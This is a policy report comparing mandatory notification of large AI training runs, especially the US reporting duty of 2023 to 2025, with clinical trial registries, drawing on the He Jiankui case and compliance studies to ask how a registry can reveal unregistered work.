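# Mandatory notification of large AI training runs, compared with clinical trial registries

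## How a registry can reveal work that was never registered

Mandatory notification of large AI training runs legally requires companies to tell a public authority when they train, or plan to train, an AI model using more than a set amount of computation. The US government required this between 2023 and 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed transparency laws that cover the same companies, and the European Union requires developers to notify it of the largest models. Clinical trial registries are an older, similar arrangement in which researchers list experiments on people, ideally before the first patient joins. One purpose of these registries is to expose experiments that someone would rather keep hidden. Whether notification could do the same for AI depends on how companies build models and on what a list can reveal about work missing from it.

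### Training runs and training compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. During training, a computer feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

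Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. One Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The US notification duty applied from 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 530,000 A100s running at full speed for a week, or 25,000 for 21 weeks.

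A developer can calculate the compute used in a finished training run by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed the chips achieved, and it is rarely close to 100%. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, does this calculation separately for each training stage. In one tiny stage, eight chips with a peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second ran for 900 seconds at 30% utilisation, for a total of 4.86×10^18 FLOP. The largest model used 4.6×10^23 FLOP across all stages, about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold of 10^25. Assuming 30% utilisation for every stage would have lowered that model's total by a factor of about 2.2.

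Training compute can also be estimated before a run starts, because the developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of training data in advance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard approximation for language models, in which training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that the model processes). A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 10^26 FLOP.

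### Why governments count compute

Before the US required notification, a government usually learned of an advanced model when its maker announced it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only the companies knew the details of their largest runs. They argue that governments can control AI more effectively through hardware than through data, algorithms or talent. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, their owners can deny others access, anyone with access can count the chips, and a handful of firms dominate chip manufacture. Algorithms, by contrast, are very easy to copy.

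Timing is probably the strongest argument for basing a reporting duty on compute. A regulator who wants notice before a run begins needs a trigger that the company can calculate in advance, and nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. Heim and Koessler add that companies have good reason to estimate compute accurately because they must budget for it. They estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at optimistic rental prices, excluding staff and experiments. A threshold at that level would therefore apply to rich companies but not to universities or small firms.

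Compute is still a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability may bring more risk, but Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is loose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, also expects a growing number of models to cross any given threshold unless lawmakers raise it.

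A few frontier developers, the companies that train models above a legal compute threshold, still carry out the largest runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that a few companies each do one or two such runs a year. The number of companies is more reliable than the number of runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4. Epoch also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. An authority that expects one or two filings a year from such a company cannot easily tell whether that number is right.

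### What absence from a list proves

You can't tell from a registry why a company is missing from it. The company may have trained nothing, stayed below the threshold, miscounted, fallen outside the law's territory, or decided to keep quiet. A nil return, which is a signed statement that there is nothing to report, helps a little because it replaces a gap with a record. But the person who signs it is the same person who would have hidden the run, and a developer nobody knows of won't file one.

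*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it compares, including the US and the EU, rely on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking whether developers disclosed the relevant runs.

A registry can still reveal unregistered work in four ways. We developed the four-part test for this report so that we could ask the same questions about very different laws.

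Matching compares the registry with a record of the work kept by someone other than the person who must register it. Trade statistics allow the same kind of comparison, because two countries record the same shipment. A September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch says only that the gap fits a pattern of chip smuggling. Matching usually produces a discrepancy like this, which someone must then explain. It requires a second record that covers the same work, a common label for pairing the entries, and a person who may see both records.

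For AI models, the obvious second record is a list of those made public. Epoch AI compiled one from company releases, leaderboards and download counts. By mid-2025 it had 33 models that Epoch estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Where developers published too little, Epoch inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known compute. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 6.4×10^25, so an underestimate of that size would put the model above the 10^26 threshold. An authority could ask about such a model, but the estimate would hardly be enough to prove a violation. A larger limitation is that the list includes only public models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes tamper-resistant devices that would let developers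 prove what their chips did. It suggests matching every public model to a verified run, but acknowledges that this would miss a model trained in private.

A gatekeeper, by contrast, is a body whose consent the work needs and which can refuse unregistered work, as a medical journal can decline to publish an unregistered trial. For a training run, the natural candidate is the cloud provider, which can refuse to supply a customer with chips. Nobody has to search for unregistered work, because the people doing it must ask the gatekeeper for consent. A gatekeeper has no effect on those who don't need its consent, such as a company with its own data centres.

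An entry with a start date earlier than its filing date proves a breach of prospective registration (registration before the work begins) without any outside record. An entry can also reveal another run that was never registered. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, and the small model's filing may list a teacher that has no filing of its own. The registry can provide this evidence only if its form requires developers to give dates and parent models.

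The last measure is a penalty for not filing. To impose it, a government need only show that the run took place, exceeded the threshold and was not filed, whereas punishing harm requires showing what a model did, to whom, and through whose fault. The penalty cannot uncover unregistered runs by itself, since, as Sastry and colleagues observe, legal penalties are possible only if the legal system knows of the violation. But it makes even slight evidence from other sources, such as a former employee, useful. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a law can also make refusal to cooperate with an inspection a violation in its own right.

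### Twenty runs, eighteen filings

Suppose that companies in one country carried out twenty training runs above the threshold in a year and filed notifications for eighteen. Alder, a start-up unknown to the authority, trained its model on rented chips and did not file. Birch, a large company, filed for two smaller models but not for a third, bigger one, which it trained on its own chips and kept for its own engineers. Cloud providers' records show twelve of the twenty runs. The other eight took place on the developers' own chips.

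| Way of exposing the run | Alder (rented chips) | Birch (own chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching filings with the cloud providers' books | Eleven of the twelve rented runs have a filing; the twelfth is Alder's | No trace, since the books do not cover Birch's chips |
| Gatekeeper: providers demand a filing number | Alder must file, give up or buy chips | No effect |
| Evidence within an entry | None, since Alder has no entry | Birch's filing for a small model names a teacher that has no filing |
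| Penalty for not filing | Nothing until evidence arrives, then a simple case | The same |

Besides identifying Alder, the matching exercise allows a rough estimate of the total number of runs. Eleven of the twelve renters filed. If companies with their own chips file at the same rate, their seven filings imply about 7.6 runs, which brings the country's total to about 19.6, compared with the nineteen the authority now knows of. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. With numbers this small, the result is only weak evidence that a run is still missing, and it can't identify that run. The assumption of equal filing rates would also fail if a company were carefully hiding a run, since it would have good reason to keep that run off rented chips.

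Birch is discovered only because someone filled in a form honestly. If the company had left out the teacher model, none of the first three ways would have revealed Birch, and there would have been no penalty until a witness came forward.

### Three kinds of undisclosed development

Alder is a developer nobody knows of, and Birch is a known developer with an unreported run. A developer could also have misdescribed a run in one of the eighteen filings. Suppose a company called Cedar filed on time but reported half its true compute or left out a stage. Matching by name would not reveal the error. Only a comparison of quantities, such as the chip-hours on the provider's invoice against the FLOP in the filing, would reveal it.

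A developer can misdescribe a training run without lying, because sources differ on which compute counts. Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually added only about 1% to it, while a recital of the EU's AI Act counts every activity meant to improve a model before deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, so the choice of what to count matters more than it did. Distillation can produce a capable model with little compute. If that model stays below the threshold, it is not undisclosed in any of the three senses, because nobody had a duty to report it.

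Baker and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND, make a similar division, adapting a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They would have inspectors check that declared computing was what the developer claimed, that known data centres account for all their use, and that nobody has hidden data centres. These checks correspond roughly to the cases of Cedar, Birch and Alder, in that order. The match is not exact because an unknown developer can rent space in a well-known data centre, as Alder did, and a famous company could build a secret one. The supply of chips doesn't rule out an unknown developer either, since Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that the top frontier developers were not using most of the world's AI compute.

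Baker and colleagues also explain that the division matters because a developer who wants to cheat will pick the route with the lowest chance of discovery. If a regime catches 90% of misdescribed runs, 60% of unreported runs by known companies and 10% of runs by unknown developers, its chance of catching a developer who can choose any route is 10%, not the average of the three. They allow one exception, for a developer who spreads small violations over several routes. In practice few companies can choose freely. A well-known company cannot become unknown, so its lowest chance of being caught would be 60%.

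### Detection, deterrence and the general picture

Detection means that the registry leads somebody to a particular missing run. Deterrence happens earlier, when a company files because it fears the consequences of not filing, and it leaves no trace in the list. Deterrence depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery. If Birch faces a $1 million fine and a one in ten chance of being found out, the expected fine is $100,000, far less than the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the chips. A company might still file to protect its reputation or because too many employees know about the run.

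A registry can also give government a general picture of who trains large models, how often, and how fast the scale grows. Sastry and colleagues call this visibility and treat it separately from enforcement. Honest filers can supply most of it. Eighteen filings out of twenty runs give a fair count, which might be enough for a ministry forecasting electricity demand. But the share of runs filed can overstate the share of compute covered. If Birch's hidden run used 10^27 FLOP and the other nineteen used 10^26 each, the filings would cover 90% of the runs but only 62% of the compute.

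## What clinical trial registration has caught and missed

Medical researchers can count the trials missing from their registries because ethics committees, which must approve experiments on people before they begin, keep their own file on each trial. In the most recent count, which covered four countries, about 6% of trials were unregistered. Nobody can make a similar count of the training runs missing from an AI registry. The people who made trial registration compulsory, however, were mainly worried about companies and researchers withholding results.

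### Why registration became compulsory

The US National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public online registry, in February 2000. Scandals over hidden results then built support for a compulsory system. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 for suppressing trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a class of painkillers raised the risk of heart disease.

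Suppose a company tests a useless drug in ten trials, two of which look good by luck, and publishes only those two. A doctor who reads the journals sees only the two successes. If all ten trials are in a public registry, the doctor can see that eight were never published and ask why. A registry also records what the researchers originally planned to measure. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in 62% of trials approved by two Danish ethics committees in 1994–95, researchers later changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome (the main result a trial is designed to measure).

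In both situations the trial is registered, and only the result is missing or altered. Finding an unregistered trial is harder, and the registry itself gives little help. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* describes the hope that registration would "identify and deter the biased suppression of trials and results". That hope covers hidden trials too, but mainly because hiding a whole trial is one way to hide a bad result.

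Since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of editors of leading journals, has required researchers to register trials before the first participant joins as a condition of publication. In 2007 the US Congress passed a law requiring researchers to register many drug and medical device trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and post the results there. In 2008 the World Medical Association added prospective registration to the Declaration of Helsinki, its code of ethics for research on people.

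### Comparing ethics files with registries

Ethics committee files can be matched against registries to find unregistered trials, because committees open them before a trial begins and for their own reasons. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) examined the plans of 347 randomised trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. Ethics committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada had approved the trials in 2016 and agreed to share the plans. The sample excluded pilot studies, phase 1 trials and trials that never recruited anybody. Pairs of reviewers checked any registration number given in a plan. If there was none, they searched four databases by title, acronym, and combination of patients and treatment, then Google.

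The reviewers found no registry entry for 20 of the trials (5.8%). Eighteen of these had no available results either, so the committee's file may be the only record of them outside the research team. Investigators registered another 33 trials only after recruiting the first patient.

Most of the same researchers had already done this analysis for trials approved in 2012. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022) found almost the same shares, which suggests that compliance had stopped improving. The 2025 paper also cites a Swiss study that found no registration for 9% of trials approved between 2016 and 2020.

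Unregistered trials are rarer in samples drawn from journals. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* starts from a random selection of published articles, and only four of its 559 trials had no registration.

| Source of the sample | Trials | No registration | Late registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics files, trials approved in 2012 | 326 | 19 (6%) | 33 (10%) |
| Ethics files, trials approved in 2016 | 347 | 20 (6%) | 33 (10%) |
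| Published articles | 559 | 4 (0.7%) | 92 (16%), all after the trial had ended |

In the 2012 sample, 21% of the trials without a journal article had no registration, compared with 2% of those with one. Journals probably account for much of this gap, because their registration rule makes unregistered trials harder to publish. Checking only published trials against a registry therefore makes compliance look nearly universal. A comparison of AI filings with publicly released models would have the same bias.

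The missing trials were mostly small. In the 2012 sample, the fifteen trials with neither a registration nor a journal article planned to recruit a median of 80 people. Ten took place at a single centre, and twelve had no industry sponsor. In the 2016 sample, 9.0% of trials without an industry sponsor were unregistered, compared with 2.8% of industry trials. This looks more like neglect than concealment, although the files don't establish motive. If so, the 6% figure mostly reflects how often busy researchers skip a form, and is weak evidence of how well a registry catches people determined to hide a trial.

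The 5.8% figure could also be slightly off in either direction. It is too high if some of the twenty trials never began, which Speich and colleagues concede is possible. It may be too low because the sample cannot include trials whose investigators never asked a committee for approval.

The method is also slow. The reviewers finished searching in July 2024, about eight and a half years after the committees had approved the trials. An audit like this can show a government how many trials go missing, but only long after most participants have finished. The researchers want ethics committees and journals to do the checking themselves.

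### The He Jiankui case

The best-known secret experiment of recent years came to light through a registry. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to try to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born from the edited embryos.

*Making sense of it all* quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua on a provincial inquiry, which found that Dr He had secretly organised his team from June 2016. According to Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, Dr He applied for ethics approval to HarMoniCare, a private hospital in Shenzhen, on 7 March 2017, and seven people signed the application. The hospital later said that its committee had held no meeting on the application and that it suspected forgery. But Marchione, chief medical reporter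 at the Associated Press, quoted the hospital administrator who headed the ethics panel as saying, "We think this is ethical."

The first two couples met Dr He to discuss consent on 10 June 2017, and six more couples joined later. In April 2018 he told several advisers that a woman was pregnant. Ryan Ferrell, his public relations adviser, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. Some of them, including a Nobel laureate, objected in private. The twins were born in October or early November, depending on the account.

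On 8 November 2018 Dr He posted a description of the trial in the public Chinese Clinical Trial Registry so that he could publish a journal article about it. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) explains that *Nature* requires authors to register human trials before submitting a manuscript, and that his team sent in its paper by about 19 November.

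The registry requires registration before the first participant joins, but the entry gave 7 March 2017 as the start of the research, twenty months before the filing date. The registry's staff noticed problems at once. Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018) reports that they told the applicants on 8 November that the trial did not meet the requirements. By 28 November the applicants had still not answered questions about ethics review, consent, design and funding.

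Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, was already looking into Dr He's work, and he found the trial documents online. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies*, published on 25 November 2018, used those documents to show that the team had recruited couples and done genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. Regalado recalled at a 2019 session, described in the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Science or science fiction*, that Dr He had not mentioned any pregnancies to him. When the article appeared, Regalado could not tell whether any child had been born.

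AP filled that gap within hours because it already had the story. Easton's *'Aggressive but delicate' reporting produces gene-editing exclusive* reproduces a memo from AP's managing editor. In it, he explains that a source had tipped off Marchione and that AP was waiting for independent experts to examine the data before publishing. AP (2018) dates a photograph of an interview with Dr He to 10 October, four weeks before the registry entry. Ferrell had planned an announcement for a month or two after a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong, which opened on 27 November.

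So the entry brought the news forward by perhaps two months and kept Dr He from controlling the announcement. It did not uncover an experiment that would otherwise have stayed secret, and nobody found the experiment by matching one record with another. Dr He disclosed it himself, and Regalado found the entry only because a journal Dr He wanted to publish in required one and anybody could read it.

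The journal's rule was also weaker than it looks. *Nature* at first considered the paper worth sending out for review, according to three people who spoke to MIT Technology Review, even though the trial was registered twenty months late. The editors cancelled the review on 26 November, after the university disowned the project.

The registry was also useful after the story broke. BioCentury's *Trial registry shows He targeting PCSK9 in human embryos* pointed out another late entry, for a separate embryo-editing trial targeting a different gene.

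On 29 November 2018 the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work, and from the next day the registry listed the CCR5 trial as suspended. The inquiry found that Dr He had forged ethical review papers and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the couples, Xinhua reported on 21 January 2019. If the forgery finding is right, a study comparing the hospital's ethics files with the registry would not have exposed him, because there would have been no genuine file to compare.

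On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that the offence was illegal medical practice, because neither he nor his two co-defendants held a doctor's licence. The offence was unrelated to the late registration, and Caixin Global had found it unclear what punishment, if any, there was for breaking the registry's rules.

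In 2019 a panel of experts proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an international registry of all gene-editing experiments and that journals refuse papers from unregistered projects. The journals' rule would again affect only scientists who want to publish. A WHO registry for gene-editing trials was in use by November 2020.

### Deadlines and fines

US law requires researchers to post results to its trial registry within twelve months of collecting the final data on the primary outcome, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, could not enforce this deadline until a 2016 rule allowed it to issue fines. In February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to post results to trials from 2007 to 2017.

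Compliance has been incomplete. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials with primary completion dates between 2014 and 2017. Investigators had registered 64% of them in advance and posted summary results in the registry for 46%, although they had reported results somewhere for 81% within five years.

British universities had a larger backlog but fewer legal obligations. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counts 1,468 trials that, as of October 2020, had no summary results in the registry more than 395 days after completion. By its count, the US reporting duty, and so the threat of a fine, applied to only four of them, though its data did not yet reflect the court ruling.

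These counts also show where a registry is most useful. Every registered trial has an entry, so anyone can list the overdue ones and ask each university about them. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, welcomed a WHO statement requiring all trials to publish their methods and results, partly because doctors and campaigners could cite it whenever someone withheld them.

Trial results have become easier to find. Of the trials that ethics committees approved in 2000–2003, 59% eventually had results available. For trials approved in 2012 the share was 82% after eight and a half years, and for those approved in 2016 it was 80%. Speich and colleagues note that the greatest progress came in the period when registration became mandatory. Other things also changed in those years, so the improvement can't all be credited to registration.

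A registry can also reveal that a published article misdescribes its trial. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* includes 389 trials with a clear primary outcome registered in advance. In 130 of them, the published article departed from the registered outcome, for instance by omitting it or introducing a new one. Finding these changes required only the registry entry and the article, not confidential files. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a company's filing with its technical report on the same model.

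### Which of these checks AI has

Clinical trial registration works best where an institution can withhold something the researcher needs. An ethics committee can refuse permission, a journal can refuse publication, and a drug regulator can keep a product off the market. Large AI training runs have only partial counterparts to these bodies.

In the US and the EU, no outside body has to approve a training run before it starts. Some companies have internal safety committees, but the companies own the committees' files, so those files are not an independent record. For developers that rent their chips, the cloud provider's billing records are closer to one. The provider knows much less than an ethics committee would, because customers don't have to explain what they use the chips for. Even so, experience in medicine suggests that routine administrative records, kept by people with no interest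 in enforcement, can be enough to measure how much is missing from a registry.

AI has very little equivalent to the journals, whose editors have power because academic careers depend on publication. A frontier developer can describe its model on its own website, or sell access without describing it at all. Large customers, such as government departments or banks, could take over part of the editors' role by refusing to buy a model without a filing number, much as *Nature* asked for a registration. This would not affect a company that lets only its own engineers use its model.

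The most important difference may be that AI has no equivalent of a drug regulator. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to submit its trials for approval, which is probably one reason industry trials are registered more often than university ones. Industry trials are also larger and have more staff to handle paperwork, so the regulator's share of the effect is hard to isolate. In the US and the EU, no authority has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its maker sells it, so no office routinely receives the full record of the experiments behind one. Frontier developers may therefore file less reliably than drug companies, even though they too are rich and have legal departments.

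Outsiders can also read clinical trial registries, so Regalado could compare what Dr He had told him with what Dr He had written there. An authority that keeps its AI filings confidential would have to rely on its own staff to make such comparisons. The Chinese registry's staff questioned the application on the day it arrived, and the public heard about the experiment from a reporter seventeen days later.

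## The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The US government kept its AI filings confidential in the same way, and it collected only one round of them. *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days from 30 October 2023 to start requiring reports from companies that train the largest models. An executive order is the president's instruction to government departments, so companies had no duty to report until the Commerce Department acted on it. The department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order four months later, before the rule was finished.

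### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order covers companies that are developing a "dual-use foundation model" or show that they intend to. The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, mostly without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or escaping human control by deception.

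Since nobody can test for these abilities before training, the order also set compute thresholds. Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold would have covered much smaller organisations. A run of 10^23 operations would take about 530 A100 chips for a week and, on Heim and Koessler's rental estimate, cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

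Companies above a threshold had to report any ongoing or planned training, and the physical and digital security that protected it from interference. They also had to report who owned and who held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they guarded them, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's consent. A third requirement was to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

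The word "planned" made this a form of prospective registration, at least in intent. But the thresholds applied to any model that "was trained" with a given amount of compute, and a planned model has not been trained. The Commerce Department later corrected this mismatch in its proposed rule.

The item on weights could have exposed a hidden model. If a company had trained a model in secret and given a copy to a partner, the partner would have had to list the copy in its own answer. An official who compared the two answers would have seen that the developer had left the model out.

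### The Defense Production Act

A president usually can't demand information from private companies without authority from Congress, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure that American industry could supply the country's defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as he thinks this necessary to administer the Act. The section also covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, holds this power.

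The bureau explained in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that makers of military aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models. It argued that the government therefore has to know how many companies can build the most capable models, and whether it should stimulate more development. The bureau said the government also has to know whether the models are reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill, whether an attacker could disable them, and what an enemy could do with them.

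Section 705(d) of the Act forbids the government to publish what companies submit unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Companies probably answer more frankly when their competitors can't read the answers, and details of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. But secrecy also means that most people who might notice a missing report can't see the submissions. An engineer who knew about a training run could not check whether the company had reported it.

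Section 705 allows the government to inspect books, records and premises and to take sworn testimony. An official would need these powers to compare a reported compute figure with a company's chip logs. Under the proposed rule, the bureau would have sent back incomplete answers, but the rule did not provide for that comparison or any other check on whether a complete answer was true.

The penalties were small. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), a law firm's note for clients, puts them at a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, a legal commentary, says they apply to wilful failures to respond and questions whether the rule would have "significant bite". The maximum fine is about one seven-thousandth of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost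 of the chips for a reportable run. Individual managers may have worried more about prison than their companies did about the fine.

### Did the Act reach so far?

Soon after the order appeared, several prominent Republicans said that the Act did not give Biden this power. Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made the case most fully in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). She accepts that section 705 is broad, but argues that it covers information necessary "to the enforcement or administration" of the Act, which exists to make sure that critical goods are available for national defence. Congress's definition of national defence includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In her view, it does not include a general wish to know about AI.

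Mehra also points to how presidents have used the Act. Truman and Eisenhower used it for military supplies and minerals, Ford for the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump for ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case the country needed something physical. AI models were not in short supply, and she thinks the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation. She expected judges to be sceptical. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*, courts hesitate to find that Congress granted a power of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly.

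Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thought the legal objection was weak. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, points out that nothing in the Act limits its use to increasing military production or prevents a survey from continuing indefinitely. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California in the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American chip companies. The bureau had also surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

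These precedents support Bullock's argument less than they seem to. Natural gas is a physical good, and the power to block foreign purchases comes from a different part of the Act. Neither case involved permanent reporting under section 705, which Bullock acknowledges the government had used mainly for one-off studies of particular industries. As early as 1992, President George H.W. Bush said that using the section to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business.

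One weakness in Mehra's argument is that she takes the purpose of the reports, which she says is to prevent discrimination, disinformation and job losses, from the opening sections, which introduce the whole order. Section 4.2 gives a different purpose, the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. She also thinks that a president could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order had a concrete link to defence needs and answered specific foreign threats. The bureau's reasoning in September 2024 partly met these conditions. Her suspicion about regulation is harder to answer, since Bullock himself welcomed the rule as "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models".

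Nobody seems to have tested the question in court. Bullock thought that only a company subject to the duty could sue, and the leading developers had no objection in principle. A company with a secret run would have been the least likely to sue, because a lawsuit would have drawn attention to it. The dispute still affected what the duty could achieve, because an official using the Act's inspection powers on an AI company would have been relying on a contested reading of a law that never mentions AI.

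### The survey of January 2024

The bureau issued its compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. It sent the survey to companies that the government had "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, according to the later proposal. The bureau did not explain in the proposal how it had identified them, though the obvious candidates were already well known in early 2024.

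A survey like this can't find a developer nobody knows of. Alder, the invented start-up that trained its model on rented chips, would not have received a letter, so it would have had no duty to answer. The survey was better suited to a known company with an unreported run. Birch, which kept its largest model for its own engineers, would have had to disclose that model, refuse to answer or give the government a false account. Each of these would have left a record. If a company with hundreds of staff answered falsely, some of them would also know.

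The mailing list was probably the survey's most useful feature, because it let the bureau see which companies had not replied. Unlike an ethics committee's files, though, the list included only companies the bureau already knew about.

Little is known about the companies' answers to the survey. Mayer Brown connects the survey with a January 2024 White House statement that the Commerce Department had begun to compel companies to report on their most powerful models, including safety test results. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, writes in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers. The government does not appear to have published how many companies it wrote to, which ones they were, or how many replied.

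The proposed rule, issued eight months after the survey, gives one indirect clue to how much the bureau learned from it. The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It added that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use", citing a public list of large models compiled by Epoch AI rather than its own survey. The bureau may have been protecting confidential answers, but an estimate that starts at zero is also what one would expect if it had learned little from the survey that Epoch had not already published.

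### The proposed quarterly rule

The rule of 11 September 2024 would have replaced the mailing list with a standing duty to report. It would have applied to every "covered U.S. person", meaning any American citizen or permanent resident, any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. A foreign company that rented American chips from abroad fell outside the definition, although the order separately planned for cloud providers to report such customers.

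Covered persons had to notify the bureau by email if they conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to conduct one within six months. Acquiring a large enough computing cluster also triggered the duty. The bureau left biological models, which had a lower threshold, to a separate survey. The duty applied whether or not the model would be dangerous.

The filing dates were 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notification had to list the runs planned for the six months after its filing date. The initial email could be short because the bureau would reply with questions on the order's subjects, from training and weights to red-teaming, and could add others. The company had 30 calendar days to answer them. It then had 14 days to correct any incomplete answer, as many times as necessary, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.

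Suppose the rule had been in force from January 2025, and a company called Dogwood planned to start a run of 2×10^26 operations on 15 September and finish it in December. The rule set no deadlines for the bureau's letters, so the dates given for them are invented.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Dogwood need not mention the run, since the six months end on 15 July |
| 15 April 2025 | Dogwood must notify the run, five months before it starts |
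| 1 May 2025 | The bureau sends its questions |
| 31 May 2025 | Answers due (30 days) |
| 10 June 2025 | The bureau finds the answers incomplete |
| 24 June 2025 | Corrected answers due (14 days) |
| 1 July 2025 | The bureau asks for clarification |
| 8 July 2025 | Clarification due (7 days) |
| 15 July 2025 | Next notification, with the run still planned |
| 15 September 2025 | Training starts |
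| 15 October 2025 | Notification of the run in progress |
| 15 January 2026 | Notification covering the quarter in which the run ended |
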